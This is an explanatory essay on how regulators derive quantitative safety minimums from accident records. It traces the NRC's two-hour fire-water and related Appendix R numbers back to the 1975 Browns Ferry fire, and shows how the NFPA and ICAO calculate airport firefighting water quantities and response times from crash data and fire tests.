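# Deriving Quantitative Design Minimums from Past Incidents in High-Risk Technologies

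## What a design minimum is and how an accident becomes a number

US nuclear power plants licensed before 1979 must keep two separate supplies of water for fighting fires, each able to meet the largest expected demand for two hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted this requirement in 1980, five years after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it remains in Appendix R of the federal reactor rules. Safety rules for aviation and the oil industry contain many similar numbers for times, volumes, crew sizes and daily oil recovery. Many of these numbers are based partly on recorded accidents, but also on tests, calculations and a good deal of judgment. The Browns Ferry fire, for example, lasted well over two hours, so the NRC did not simply copy its figure from the accident. Anyone who wants to set a comparable number for a technology with a short history needs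 to know how much each of these sources contributed.

### Terms

An incident is any recorded departure from safe operation, and an accident is an incident that caused serious harm or damage. For example, a smoldering waste bin at a nuclear plant is an incident, while the Browns Ferry fire was also an accident. The incident record is the collection of documented incidents, including whatever investigators measured in each, from which a regulator or engineer derives a number.

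A design minimum is the smallest quantity of a safety resource (water, time, staff, equipment) that a rule or standard accepts. The two-hour water supply and the five-person fire brigade that the NRC requires at the same plants are both examples. A minimum is less than a recommended amount. The insurance engineers at AXA XL Risk Consulting describe the water demands calculated in their fire water guide as enough for credible fire emergencies, but expressly not as an "ideal" supply.

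The design basis is the set of events and conditions that a system must withstand, and engineers calculate the system's minimums from it. For reactor cooling, the NRC's General Design Criteria define the relevant accident as any break in the cooling system's piping, up to the complete rupture of the largest pipe. Margin is the amount by which a requirement exceeds the demand expected from the record or the calculation. If the worst expected fire needs 800 cubic meters of water and the rule requires 1,000, the margin is 200 cubic meters, or 25 percent.

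Exposure is the amount of operation during which incidents could have occurred. Ten reactors that each ran for twenty years supply 200 reactor-years of exposure. Exceedance probability is the chance that an event in a given period demands more than a stated quantity. If fires that need more than 1,000 cubic meters occur in one year out of fifty on average, the exceedance probability of 1,000 cubic meters is 0.02 per year. The return period is the average time between events that exceed a given size. It is the inverse of the yearly exceedance probability, here 1/0.02, or fifty years.

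Return periods are easy to misread. In *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, a review of how the nuclear industry responded to its own accidents, Blandford and May (2012) object to the phrase "once in a thousand years", which people had used for both the 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France and the event that set off the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Rare events arrive at random, and the world has many reactors that run for decades. The chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the yearly exceedance probability. With *p* = 0.001, the chance for a single site over forty years is about 4 percent. For a hundred sites over the same period, if floods strike them independently, the chance of at least one such event is about 98 percent, and the expected number of events is four.

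### From accident to rule

Deriving a rule from an accident takes seven steps, which an invented example can illustrate. In this example, a regulator wants to set a minimum duration for the fire water supply at a class of industrial plant.

Deriving a design minimum begins with recording what the response to each incident required. For a fire, this means how long the crew applied water, at what rate, and with how many people. An investigation that fully explains a fire's cause but omits the hose flow rate is of little use here. Suppose investigators have documented ten fires in which crews needed water for 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60 and 150 minutes.

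Next the regulator chooses which events count. It might exclude the 150-minute fire, for example, if the fire happened at a type of plant that nobody builds any more. The regulator can also select events by frequency. The NRC proposed a formal version of this test in July 2026, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a plan to rewrite much of its rulebook. The agency's draft guidance sorts accidents by their initiating event, which is the first thing to go wrong, such as a pipe break. Initiating events with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (one in 10,000 reactor-years, or about once a century in a fleet of 100 reactors) would belong to the design basis. Those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ would fall beyond it, and designers could analyze them with realistic rather than conservative assumptions. Rarer events would be considered not credible and would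 need no analysis unless another regulation requires it. NRC staff would compare the upper 95 percent confidence bound on each event's frequency with these thresholds, so an event would be more likely to count when there is little data on it.

What a regulator counts can matter as much as where it draws the line. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, noted in its letter on the proposal, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), that another method used for advanced reactors counts whole sequences of failures and uses different cut-offs. Suppose a pipe break has a frequency of 10⁻³ per year, and a pump then fails one time in a hundred. The break alone is above a 10⁻⁴ line, but the whole sequence, at 10⁻⁵, is below it. The NRC preferred to count initiating events, such as the pipe break,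 because sequence frequencies typically require a full risk assessment, which its older licensing rules do not demand.

The regulator must then choose a quantity to regulate, one that investigators measured in past events and that inspectors can check at a plant. Volume of water is flow multiplied by time, so a rule could fix the gallons, the flow or the hours. Appendix R fixes the hours and leaves the flow to each plant's fire hazard analysis. Two compliant plants can therefore hold quite different amounts of water.

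A minimum based on duration depends on how much of the record it has to cover. Covering all ten fires takes 150 minutes, covering nine takes 60, and covering half takes less than 30. Including the longest fire raises the minimum from one hour to two and a half, and whether ten fires are enough data to justify that increase is a statistical question.

The next step is to add a margin, which may be only loosely based on the incident record. The emergency lighting requirement in the NRC's fire rule is an example. Batteries that last about two hours are usually enough to light people's way out of a building. At a reactor, operators may also need light to reach valves and switches that they work by hand, during the fire and for some time afterward. The NRC (1980) chose eight hours to give the plant time to restore normal lighting "with a margin for unanticipated events". Three commenters asked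 for two hours and five for a figure specific to each plant. The agency conceded that less than eight hours might well be adequate, but kept eight partly because the longer-lasting units cost little more.

Testing comes after the number or measure is written down. In early reviews, NRC staff let some plants protect vital cables with fire-retardant coatings, along with detection and suppression systems, without a fixed distance between redundant cables. The staff changed its position after laboratory tests, and the 1980 rule did not credit such coatings as fire barriers.

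Later events should prompt revision of a design minimum, but this step fails most often. Blandford and May found that all three major nuclear power accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had precursors, meaning incidents that would have become accidents if one or more further safeguards had failed. Often the precursor had occurred at another site or in another country. Operators more often adopted lessons that also made plants more efficient, such as standardized procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defenses. Even a revised rule may not apply to every plant. The NRC applied only three sections of its 1980 rule to all the older plants, those on protection of shutdown equipment, emergency lighting and the collection of leaking pump oil. Under the other sections, it let older plants keep features that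 its staff had already approved.

Regulators can also specify protection directly, without first choosing a design basis event. The NRC did this when it set fire protection rules for the equipment that shuts a reactor down safely, reasoning that nobody can predict the specific conditions under which a fire will start and spread. A plant could separate its redundant systems with a barrier rated for three hours, a one-hour barrier plus automatic detection and suppression, or 20 feet of clear space plus the same automatic systems.

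### Where the numbers come from

The value of a design minimum can draw on the incident record, experiments, calculation from physics, and expert judgment. US nuclear law roughly covers the last three. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reproduces the federal definition of design bases. Under that definition, the values that bound a design come either from generally accepted "state-of-the-art" practices or from analysis, by calculation or experiment, of a postulated accident. Accepted practice is largely expert judgment that has become customary. The definition does not list the incident record as a separate source, but an accident can still affect the values indirectly by changing what engineers accept or what they think worth postulating.

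The demands in the accident record arose under real conditions, with smoke, confusion and broken equipment, but the record contains only what happened to occur and what somebody thought to measure. Experimenters can repeat an event and vary one condition at a time, though often on a smaller scale and with a crew that knows what is coming. Engineers can calculate the demands of events that nobody has seen, such as the rupture of a reactor's largest pipe, but the results are only as accurate as the assumptions. For natural hazards, they combine calculation with the record, using measurements of past tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes to calculate the winds or ground motion that a plant should withstand.

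Judgment fills the many gaps. The principles behind the 1980 fire rule came from plants that insurers had classed as "Improved Risk" or "Highly Protected Risk", and so reflected what underwriters regarded as good practice. The minimum test pressure for fire hoses, 300 pounds per square inch, came from a consensus standard of the National Fire Protection Association, the US body that writes most fire codes. For the fire brigade, the NRC considered the actions a brigade might have to perform and judged five people the smallest sufficient number, including "some margin for unanticipated events".

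Most real minimums mix these sources. The two-hour water supply is typical, since it draws on an accident, a calculated flow rate and a judgment about how long any fire should last. The mix affects whether a minimum can be used in a new setting. One based mainly on physics may carry over if the physics is the same, but one based on the habits of a particular industry may not carry over at all.

### Preventing an accident and responding to one

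The NRC's fire protection guide gives plants two aims, to minimize the probability of a fire and its consequences. Limits on combustible materials and ignition sources serve the first aim, while water, hoses, a trained brigade and emergency lighting serve the second. Two hours of fire water, four hours without electric power and three minutes to reach a burning aircraft are all minimums for response, and they matter only once prevention has failed.

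Preventive and response minimums need different evidence. To set a preventive minimum, a regulator has to know how often accidents begin, which requires data on exposure as well as a count of accidents. The regulator also has to estimate how many more accidents would have begun without the safeguard. A response minimum depends on what happened during each accident, such as how much water the crew used or how long the power stayed off. One well-documented accident can provide useful evidence of these details, but not of how often to expect another accident.

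Response capacity cannot always replace prevention. The proposed version of the 1980 rule would have let plants either collect lubricating oil leaking from reactor coolant pumps before it could burn or install a system to put out the fire. The NRC withdrew the second option because it concluded that suppression systems do not adequately protect against fires started by earthquakes. Prevention cannot always replace response capacity either. Blandford and May argue that some events will always surprise designers, and cite the magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia in 2011. They want regulators to strengthen defenses, mitigation and emergency response together, so that plants can cope with events nobody anticipated.

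### Why regulators want a number, and what it can hide

Before 1980 the NRC had a general requirement for fire protection, but plant owners and agency staff repeatedly disagreed about whether particular measures satisfied it. When the agency proposed specific requirements, many owners asked it to return to general goals. The NRC refused because general wording had caused the disputes. With a numerical requirement, an inspector can measure a tank or time a battery lamp, and can compare one plant with another. A numerical minimum also limits what owners can justify by analysis. Some owners wanted permission to omit hose stations wherever they could show that other protection was adequate. The agency answered that no analysis can identify hazards carefully enough to justify less than one effective hose stream at every location that matters to safety.

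Specific requirements also have drawbacks. The proposed rule called for "fresh" water and an "underground" main, and commenters objected to both. Salt water also puts out fires. The staff had written "fresh" to spare plants problems unrelated to fire, and had not meant to forbid pipes above ground, so the agency dropped both words. If nobody had objected, later engineers might have thought the words came from the lessons of a fire. The eight-hour lamps carry a similar risk. An engineer who finds the figure in the rule without the reasoning about cost could easily conclude that operators need eight hours to shut down a reactor.

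Compliance can also replace thinking about the hazard, especially when the technology changes. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised this concern about the NRC's requirements for station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. Those requirements grew out of experience with reactors cooled by ordinary water. The committee warned that for designs with new coolants and little operating history, analyzing the same events is necessary but may not be sufficient.

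The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let plant owners propose their own criteria, based on estimates of risk or on performance, in place of existing prescriptive limits. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC (2026) announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, he expects the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The advisory committee generally supports the plan and agrees that some prescriptive rules are too conservative, but warned that removing them could introduce new vulnerabilities. Whether a limit can safely be removed depends on why it was set, and many were set because of a particular accident.

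## Water for nuclear plant fires, set from a single accident

The NRC wrote its two-hour water requirement after one fire and published its reasons, so the number can be traced to the accident. On March 22, 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry checked for air leaks by holding a lit candle to an opening where electrical cables passed through a wall. The draft pulled the flame into a temporary polyurethane seal, which ignited along with the cables. The fire spread from the cable spreading room, directly under the control room, into the Unit 1 reactor building.

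The Browns Ferry fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to plant safety, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) gives the duration as about seven and a half hours. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) places the major damage in an area of roughly 40 by 20 feet that was dense with cables. Once the insulation had burned off, the cables shorted together and operators lost control of many valves, pumps and blowers, including redundant safety equipment. The water above the reactor core fell from its normal 201 inches to 43, and Touran (2022), in *The Browns Ferry Fire*, estimates that only about an hour remained before the core would have been exposed.

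For most of the fire, nobody used water on it. The times here come from the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The fire department from nearby Athens arrived at 1:45 p.m., but plant staff considered water too risky and would not allow it. Workers discharged the fixed carbon dioxide system in the cable spreading room three times and reported the fire there out at 4:20 p.m. In the reactor building, the fire kept burning about 20 feet above the floor, where crews had trouble reaching it. The plant finally authorized water at about 7:00 p.m., and the fire was out by 7:45. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that workers followed a rope through the smoke and that one climbed an eight-foot wall to bring the nozzle closer. NRC staff later counted less than half an hour of hose work, which fits these times if the crew spent part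 of the 45 minutes getting into position.

### Why the NRC considered two hours enough

An NRC review group reported on the fire in February 1976, and the agency issued guidelines that May. The binding rule, Appendix R, followed in November 1980 (NRC, *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest*, 2014). In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), the review group did not think that every plant needed to act on every recommendation, and asked for a balanced approach that took each plant's design into account.

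Tedesco (1980), an NRC licensing official, sent plant owners the Federal Register notice that explains the two-hour water supply. One commenter had asked why two hours was enough when the Browns Ferry fire lasted well over two hours. The staff first answered that all the investigations clearly showed that immediate use of water would have put the fire out much earlier. Once the crew did start using water, they extinguished the fire within half an hour with a single hose stream.

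The staff would find any plant unacceptable unless some combination of manual and automatic firefighting could control and extinguish, within two hours, any fire that could threaten safe shutdown. They therefore considered a two-hour water supply adequate. They added that the required volume assumes the maximum flow rate. Crews put out most fires at much lower rates, so the reserved water would in practice last far longer than two hours.

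Two hours is four times the half hour, which is the only measurement in this argument, and the staff did not derive the factor of four. They set two hours as the longest that a fire at any plant may take to put out. If an owner's analysis showed a fire that would take three hours, a larger water tank would not be enough under this reasoning. The owner would have to change the plant, for example by adding sprinklers or removing combustible material.

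The commenter had compared how long the fire lasted with how long the water supply would last, but water is used only while someone is spraying it. The staff sized the supply for the time the response would have taken if people had acted as they should. This makes sense only if the rest of the rule corrects the original mistake. Appendix R addresses that mistake by requiring hoses that reach every important location and fire brigade training on fires in cables and energized electrical equipment. If a future crew hesitated anyway, the tank would still be full when they started spraying, but the fire might be much larger.

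How long the fire would have lasted if water had been used promptly is still a guess. By evening it had spread further than it would have if attacked in the first minutes, so the half hour may overstate the time needed. But some of the insulation had already burned away, which made the remaining fire easier to put out. One accident is not enough to tell which effect was larger. The staff's reply also gives no flow rate for the hose, so the half hour cannot be converted into gallons.

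The evidence for water itself is stronger. The Browns Ferry fire burned for hours while crews tried other means and went out soon after they turned to water, which is close to a before-and-after comparison. But one fire cannot give a typical duration, and the staff had others to look at. In the NRC's *Guidelines for Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (1976), they counted 32 fires in about 250 reactor-years of US operation, or roughly one every eight reactor-years, which they rounded to one in ten. A table of how long crews had needed to put out each of the 32 would have been a better basis for a duration than Browns Ferry alone, but the reply to the commenter cites no such table.

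### From hours to gallons

Appendix R sets only a duration, so the staff added a volume in the July 1981 version of their guidance, Branch Technical Position CMEB 9.5-1. Merrick's *Fire Protection Report Supplement* reproduces the text in a comparison that the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), made between Browns Ferry and the guidance before restarting Unit 2. The guidance bases the water supply on the largest expected flow for two hours, "but not less than 300,000 gallons". That flow is 500 gallons a minute for hoses plus the largest design demand of any one sprinkler or deluge system. (A deluge system has open nozzles that all discharge together.) A plant that relies on tanks should have two, each large enough for the whole demand.

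A 300,000-gallon tank can supply 2,500 gallons a minute for 120 minutes. Hoses use 500 of that, leaving 2,000 for sprinklers. If a plant's largest sprinkler system needs only 1,000 gallons a minute, the calculated requirement is 1,500 × 120, or 180,000 gallons, so the 300,000-gallon minimum applies instead. The tank would then last 200 minutes at full demand. If the largest system needs 3,000 gallons a minute, the plant must hold 3,500 × 120, or 420,000 gallons.

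These volumes are far larger than Browns Ferry required. Even if the single hose stream had delivered the full allowance of 500 gallons a minute, half an hour of spraying would have used 15,000 gallons, a twentieth of the minimum. With the sprinklers off, a full tank could supply the hose allowance for ten hours, longer than the entire fire. The guidance also calls for enough supply to refill a tank within eight hours, which for 300,000 gallons is 625 gallons a minute, more than the hoses would draw. The staff were therefore right that the reserve lasts much longer than two hours in most fires. Most of the volume is for sprinklers, so it depends much more on the design of each plant's largest system than on the 1975 fire.

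The number has little effect at Browns Ferry itself, because the plant pumps its fire water from the Wheeler Reservoir, which TVA described as an unlimited supply. The plant did not run short of water during the 1975 fire either. Its staff had withheld permission to use water, and the cable spreading room had no fire hoses or standpipes, the fixed pipes that feed them.

### What came from the insurers

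According to the NRC's history, fire protection experts favored water by the late 1960s, even around electrical equipment, because tests and experience had shown that it quickly smothers and cools a growing fire. Steel mills used it in their cable rooms. Before the accident, fire insurance associations had recommended water systems for civilian nuclear plants, but the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, disagreed. It had little data on nuclear plant fires and feared that water would short out backup safety systems, so it encouraged fixed carbon dioxide systems instead. David Notley, the NRC's first fire safety expert, thought it ironic that regulators had dismissed outside experience because they believed nuclear power was a special case.

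The fire led regulators to accept this advice gradually. In 1976 the NRC staff recommended water if other agents did not immediately put out a cable fire. By 1981 they stated more firmly in their guidance that water "will promptly extinguish such fires".

Insurers also influenced the numbers. The staff named three documents as particularly useful in writing their guidance. One was a set of international guidelines published for the nuclear insurance pools in 1974, before the fire, another was a specification for new plants by two US insurance groups, and the third was the review group's report on Browns Ferry. Appendix R drew on underwriters' practice too, and the NRC described a separate fire water system with two supplies as a basic requirement for any modern industrial site in the United States. National Fire Protection Association standards determine how much water the sprinklers need.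 For the two hours, however, the NRC cited only the fire and the staff's own limit in its reply, not an insurer or a standard.

Insurers care mainly about property, and property damage can be a poor guide to reactor safety. Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001), a study of 25 nuclear plant fires for the NRC, describes the Browns Ferry fire as "not especially severe" from a traditional fire protection standpoint, although it seriously threatened the reactor. A modest fire in the wrong place can disable both copies of a safety system. The NRC could learn from other industrial sites how to put such a fire out, but it had to decide for itself how to keep the copies apart.

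### The other numbers in Appendix R

The three-hour rating for fire barriers comes partly from insurance practice. Most sites in the insurers' "Improved Risk" class required barriers that could resist a standard test fire for two to four hours. The NRC reasoned that a nuclear plant contains relatively little to burn but that a fire could have serious consequences, and chose three hours. It expected this to give crews and automatic systems ample time to control any fire. Three hours is less than half as long as the Browns Ferry fire burned, so the rating also depends on people fighting the fire promptly. The 1976 guidelines had asked designers to plan barriers for a more pessimistic case, a fire burning at its peak rate that nobody had yet tried to put out.

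The staff also explained the one-hour barrier that a plant may combine with automatic systems. Those systems start only after a fire has produced enough smoke or heat to trigger them, and the barrier protects the second set of equipment until the fire is out. The staff did not explain the 20 feet of clear space. An earlier draft had allowed credit for 50 feet, but the agency dropped that provision. The Browns Ferry record does not clearly support 20 feet either, since the burned area was about 40 feet long. However, that fire spread along cables, and the rule allows nothing combustible in the gap.

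The NRC allowed 20 feet of clear space without automatic suppression inside some reactor containments because fires from materials brought in temporarily are less likely there while the plant is running. The distance is the same with or without suppression, which suggests that the staff did not calculate it from how far heat travels.

The NRC set the size of the five-person fire brigade by judgment, as it did the eight-hour lights, but it also looked at industrial practice. Most modern factories that would cost about as much to replace as a nuclear plant had a full-time fire department with its own fire engines. The NRC considered that unnecessary because the fire hazards at a nuclear plant are less severe, but it refused to let owners justify a brigade smaller than five. The shift supervisor cannot be one of the five because the supervisor may be needed elsewhere if a fire affects the reactor.

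Appendix R also requires a six-hour reserve of breathing air, three times as long as the two-hour water supply and much closer to the length of the Browns Ferry fire. Firefighters may need air for as long as there is smoke, even when no one is using a hose. At Browns Ferry, the man on the wall had to leave when his air tank ran out.

The last number is 72 hours, the time allowed to repair fire damage to equipment needed only for cold shutdown, when the cooling water has cooled below boiling. One set of the equipment needed for hot shutdown, when the nuclear reaction has stopped but the water is still hot and under pressure, must still work after a fire without repairs. Commenters called the time requirements excessive. The NRC answered that in some plants a fire in one area could disable the systems for both kinds of shutdown, so it had to specify a minimum capability and a time for each.

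The Browns Ferry fire supports treating the equipment that keeps the core covered differently from the equipment that finishes cooling the reactor. Operators had about an hour before the core would have been exposed, which left no time for lengthy repairs to the first kind, but the rest of the cooling could wait longer. However, the fire gives no reason to choose a limit of 72 hours over 48 or 96, and the NRC described the limit only as providing a margin.

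### What later fires, tests and rules changed

Later fires did not provide a better basis for the two hours. The Sandia study covers 25 fires from 1968 to 1996, chosen because they were severe, threatened reactor safety or bore on methods for estimating risk. Because this was not a representative sample, the study draws no statistics from it on how long fires last. The sample does include large turbine building fires and fires that overwhelmed a fixed suppression system, so neither Browns Ferry nor the design flow of a sprinkler system is the upper limit for water demand.

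Tests had a greater effect on how plants met the barrier ratings. The NRC tested several materials that plants had used to protect cables and found that they did not perform as designed. In one test of a product called Hemyc, the outer covering shrank and opened joints through which fire could have reached the cables. The agency contacted 11 plants that used it, asked the affected plants to evaluate all their fire barriers, and later concluded that the issues were resolved. The required ratings did not change, but the tests showed that some plants had less protection than expected from the ratings.

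Since 2004, owners have been able to choose an approach based on National Fire Protection Association Standard 805, which requires them to achieve an outcome rather than follow a specified technique. They can use estimates of risk, down to individual components, to decide where protection matters most. The NRC approved the first such program in 2010, at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, and has since approved 26 more. It expects no further plants to apply. At these plants, the 20-foot and three-hour requirements are no longer the only starting point for showing that a reactor can shut down safely.

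For new reactors, the NRC asks designers to assume that a fire in any one area disables everything there, so 20 feet of clear space within an area provides no protection and redundant equipment has to go in separate areas. The two-hour water requirement has lasted longer and was still in the copy of the federal rules that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026.

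## Water for aircraft fires, set from a collection of accidents

The NRC chose two hours of water mainly on the basis of one fire, whereas the experts who set the minimum water for airports had records from more than a hundred accidents. They calculated the minimum by multiplying an area by a flow rate and a time, which came largely from fire tests, and used the accidents to decide how far they could shrink the area. *Methodologies for Calculating Firefighting Agent Quantities Needed to Combat Aircraft Crash Fires* (Scheffey, Darwin and Hunt, 2012) reconstructed this calculation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and compared it with later crashes.

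Several organizations publish minimums for the water needed to fight aircraft fires. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, issues international standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the legal minimum for US airports in Part 139 of its rules. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) has a more demanding consensus standard, NFPA 403. Scheffey and colleagues used it as their baseline because its reasoning is the best documented.

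### The critical area

Until 1970, ICAO based the amount of firefighting water an airport needed on the fuel load and passenger capacity of the aircraft it served. In March 1970, a panel of rescue and firefighting experts met in Montreal and agreed to base it instead on the area around a crashed aircraft that firefighters must protect so that the people inside can get out. Longer aircraft carry more passengers, so the panel made this area a rectangle as long as the aircraft. Members proposed five ways to set the width, but the panel could not find one rule that suited aircraft of every size.

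Fire tests helped settle the width. In 1969 George Geyer of the FAA burned jet fuel in three pits, each 10 by 30 feet, beside a 40-foot section of airliner fuselage. He found that when a wind of 10 to 12 miles per hour blew the flames toward the fuselage, the fire would penetrate the skin within 40 seconds. He extrapolated that a long-burning fire could damage an aluminum fuselage from up to 80 feet upwind. A fire 20 feet downwind did no damage.

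The panel met again in 1972 with Geyer's method in hand and defined the theoretical critical area, *A*, from the aircraft's overall length *L* and the width of its fuselage *w*:

- *A* = *L* × (12 m + *w*) for aircraft shorter than 20 m
- *A* = *L* × (30 m + *w*) for aircraft of 20 m or more

Thirty meters is about 100 feet, which equals Geyer's 80 feet upwind plus 20 feet downwind.

Controlling a fire in this rectangle keeps the aircraft's skin from melting, but it does not necessarily clear a safe path for people on the ground. Engineers at the consulting firm Gage Babcock & Associates, who studied airport fire services for the FAA at about the same time, calculated the heat on a passenger escaping from a Boeing 747. With the fire 92 feet away, the passenger would suffer third-degree burns while still leaving the aircraft. At 128 feet, the passenger could cover only a short distance before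 being burned that badly. According to ICAO's *Airport Services Manual* (2015), the critical area, which ICAO adopted in 1976, is also meant to provide escape routes. By the Gage engineers' figures, it can do so only if people leave on the side away from the fire or wait until firefighters have controlled it.

### The cut to two thirds

The 1972 panel thought real crash fires were smaller than the theoretical area, so it defined a practical critical area two thirds the size of the theoretical one. It cited a study of actual fires and a comparison of water use. In 99 of 106 accidents with usable data (93 percent), firefighters had used less water than the panel was recommending. With a sample this small, the true share could be roughly 87 to 97 percent.

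Scheffey and colleagues write that the study "supposedly" verified the two thirds, and report that others have questioned the basis of both statements. They turned to two older studies for independent support. The Gage engineers had found 27 accidents with enough photographs to estimate the size of the fire. The largest fire covered an area equal to 75 percent of the aircraft's length times its wingspan, and all but two covered less than 60 percent. A 1972 British study found that firefighters used more water than the panel's 1970 quantities in 15 percent of incidents. That is about twice the share implied by 99 of 106, although the two comparisons may not have used the same recommended amounts.

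The comparison of water use has a weakness that a larger sample would not fix, because firefighters can use only the water they have, plus whatever arrives from outside. If an airport's trucks carried less than the panel recommended, the accident would probably count among the 99 however much water the fire needed. *Rapid Response of Airport Emergency Services Hindered by Weather and Other Factors* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1995), by the airport safety consultant Victor Hewes, cites reports by the US pilots' union around 1970 showing that more than half of the country's commercial airports had little or no emergency equipment. The figures for the 99 accidents are also for total water, so they don't directly show whether the area should shrink by a third, a half or not at all.

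Scheffey and colleagues report a separate objection from Hewes. He argues that the one-third reduction was meant for the Gage engineers' rectangle, length times wingspan, and that the panel applied it to Geyer's, which was already smaller. For an Airbus A330-200, length times wingspan is about 38,200 square feet, and two thirds of that is about 25,500. The full theoretical area for aircraft of its category is almost the same, at 24,156 square feet. The panel's cut reduces that to 16,104, or 42 percent of length times wingspan.

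Hewes's arithmetic is right, but later fires suggest that the smaller area is still adequate for most survivable crashes. Scheffey and colleagues estimated the burned area in 33 accidents from photographs, video and official reports. In all but four, the fire covered no more than 68 percent of the theoretical area, and in more than half it covered a quarter or less. Three of the four exceptions were unsurvivable crashes into buildings, and the fourth, at Guantanamo Bay in 1993, also set 30 acres of brush alight. The accident closest to the limit was at Toronto in 2005, when an Airbus A340 ran off the runway. The fire covered 68 percent of the theoretical area, and all 309 people aboard escaped.

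### From area to gallons

The total water requirement under NFPA 403 is the sum of three quantities:

*Q* = *Q*1 + *Q*2 + *Q*3

*Q*1 is the water for bringing the fire under control in the practical critical area, *Q*2 is for keeping it under control and putting it out, and *Q*3 is for fighting fire inside the cabin. Each quantity has a different origin.

*Q*1 is the practical critical area multiplied by the foam application rate and by one minute. The rate comes from tests in which Geyer put out pools of burning jet fuel 70 to 140 feet across. With aqueous film-forming foam, which spreads a thin film over the fuel, he needed 0.04 to 0.06 gallons per minute per square foot to control the fire in 60 seconds. He recommended 0.13 because real fires involve conditions that his tests did not, and both ICAO and the NFPA adopted his figure. The required rate is therefore two to three times the rate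 needed in the tests, which offsets much of the risk from cutting the area.

The 1972 panel admitted that it had "no objective method" of calculating *Q*2. It considered the aircraft's maximum weight, passenger capacity and fuel load, and plotted them on a graph. It then published *Q*2 as a percentage of *Q*1, rising from 3 percent in the smallest category to 170 percent in the largest, but did not explain how it derived the percentages from the graph. The NFPA still uses nearly the same scale, extended to 190 percent for the biggest aircraft.

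Scheffey and colleagues suspect that the percentages follow the aircraft's length times its wingspan, so that *Q*1 and *Q*2 together would cover the whole footprint. This fits most airliners well. In category 8, covering the footprint would require a *Q*2 about 1.6 times *Q*1, and the standard uses 1.52. In category 4, which covers small propeller airliners, it would require 1.15 times *Q*1, but the standard uses 0.58, so the footprint cannot be the whole explanation.

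*Q*3 is only loosely based on accidents. During a revision of NFPA 403 in the early 1990s, the pilots' union submitted records of how much water crews had used at crashes and asked for larger *Q*1 and *Q*2. The technical committee considered the evidence insufficient for that but accepted that crews needed a separate supply for hand-held hoses. It introduced *Q*3 in the 1998 edition, explaining that aircraft had become more crashworthy and that recent incidents had shown the need for water to fight fires inside them. The committee took the flow from standard fire hoses and chose ten minutes by judgment. In 2003 it doubled the flow for the largest category to allow for two hoses on each deck of the Airbus A380.

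Category 8, for example, covers aircraft from 160 up to 200 feet long, such as the Boeing 767-300 and the Airbus A300. The NFPA bases its calculation on an aircraft at the top of the range, 199.8 feet long and 22.9 feet wide. The published areas imply that the NFPA rounds 30 meters to 98 feet.

- Theoretical critical area: 199.8 × (98 + 22.9) = 24,156 square feet
- Practical critical area: two thirds of 24,156 = 16,104 square feet
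- *Q*1: 16,104 × 0.13 × 1 minute = about 2,090 gallons
- *Q*2: 152 percent of *Q*1 = about 3,180 gallons
- *Q*3: two hoses at 125 gallons a minute for 10 minutes = 2,500 gallons
- Total: about 7,780 gallons

Only *Q*1, about 27 percent of the total, follows from measured fires and tests, and the rest is based on expert judgment. The choice of dimensions adds a further margin, since the same calculation for an actual Airbus A300 gives 6,980 gallons, about 10 percent less.

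*Q*3 is hard to check because accident records rarely show how much water crews used inside a cabin. Scheffey and colleagues tried a formula from building fires, assuming that half the length of the cabin was burning. It gave 258 gallons a minute for category 8, close to the required 250, but 416 for category 9, where the requirement is also 250. They warn that nobody has verified the formula for aircraft.

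### Getting there in time

The water is useful only if it arrives before conditions in the cabin become fatal. Scheffey and colleagues express this as an inequality:

*T*V + *T*E ≤ *T*B

*T*V is the time the first truck takes to arrive, *T*E is the time it takes to reduce the fire by 90 percent, and *T*B is the time until the fire threatens the occupants' lives. Tom Lindemann, a former member of the NFPA committee, supplied the usual values. A fuel fire burns through aluminum skin in about one minute. Insulation keeps the cabin survivable until the windows melt at about three minutes, after which the temperature quickly passes 400°F. If crews need one minute to control the fire, they have two minutes to get there.

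NFPA 403 therefore requires the first truck to reach any point on an operational runway within two minutes. ICAO recommends two minutes but requires only three, and the FAA also allows three, measured to the midpoint of the farthest runway. Three minutes of driving and one of firefighting add up to four, so a fire service can meet either three-minute limit and still arrive too late by Lindemann's estimate. The three-minute limit was in ICAO's standards by 1970, and the panel accepted it as an upper bound. The Gage engineers also recommended a three-minute maximum, though they acknowledged that most authorities thought this was too long to save everyone.

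The FAA's limit is weaker still because it is measured to the runway's midpoint. An FAA advisory group found that, of 194 accidents and incidents whose position along the runway was known, 150 had ended in the first or last quarter of the runway or beyond it. The group recommended measuring to the far end. Hewes adds in his Flight Safety Foundation article that the FAA and ICAO limits assume good visibility. At Little Rock in 1999, crews searching for a wrecked airliner in a storm reached it 16 minutes after the alarm. They controlled the fire in 60 seconds, but by then all but one of the survivors had left the aircraft.

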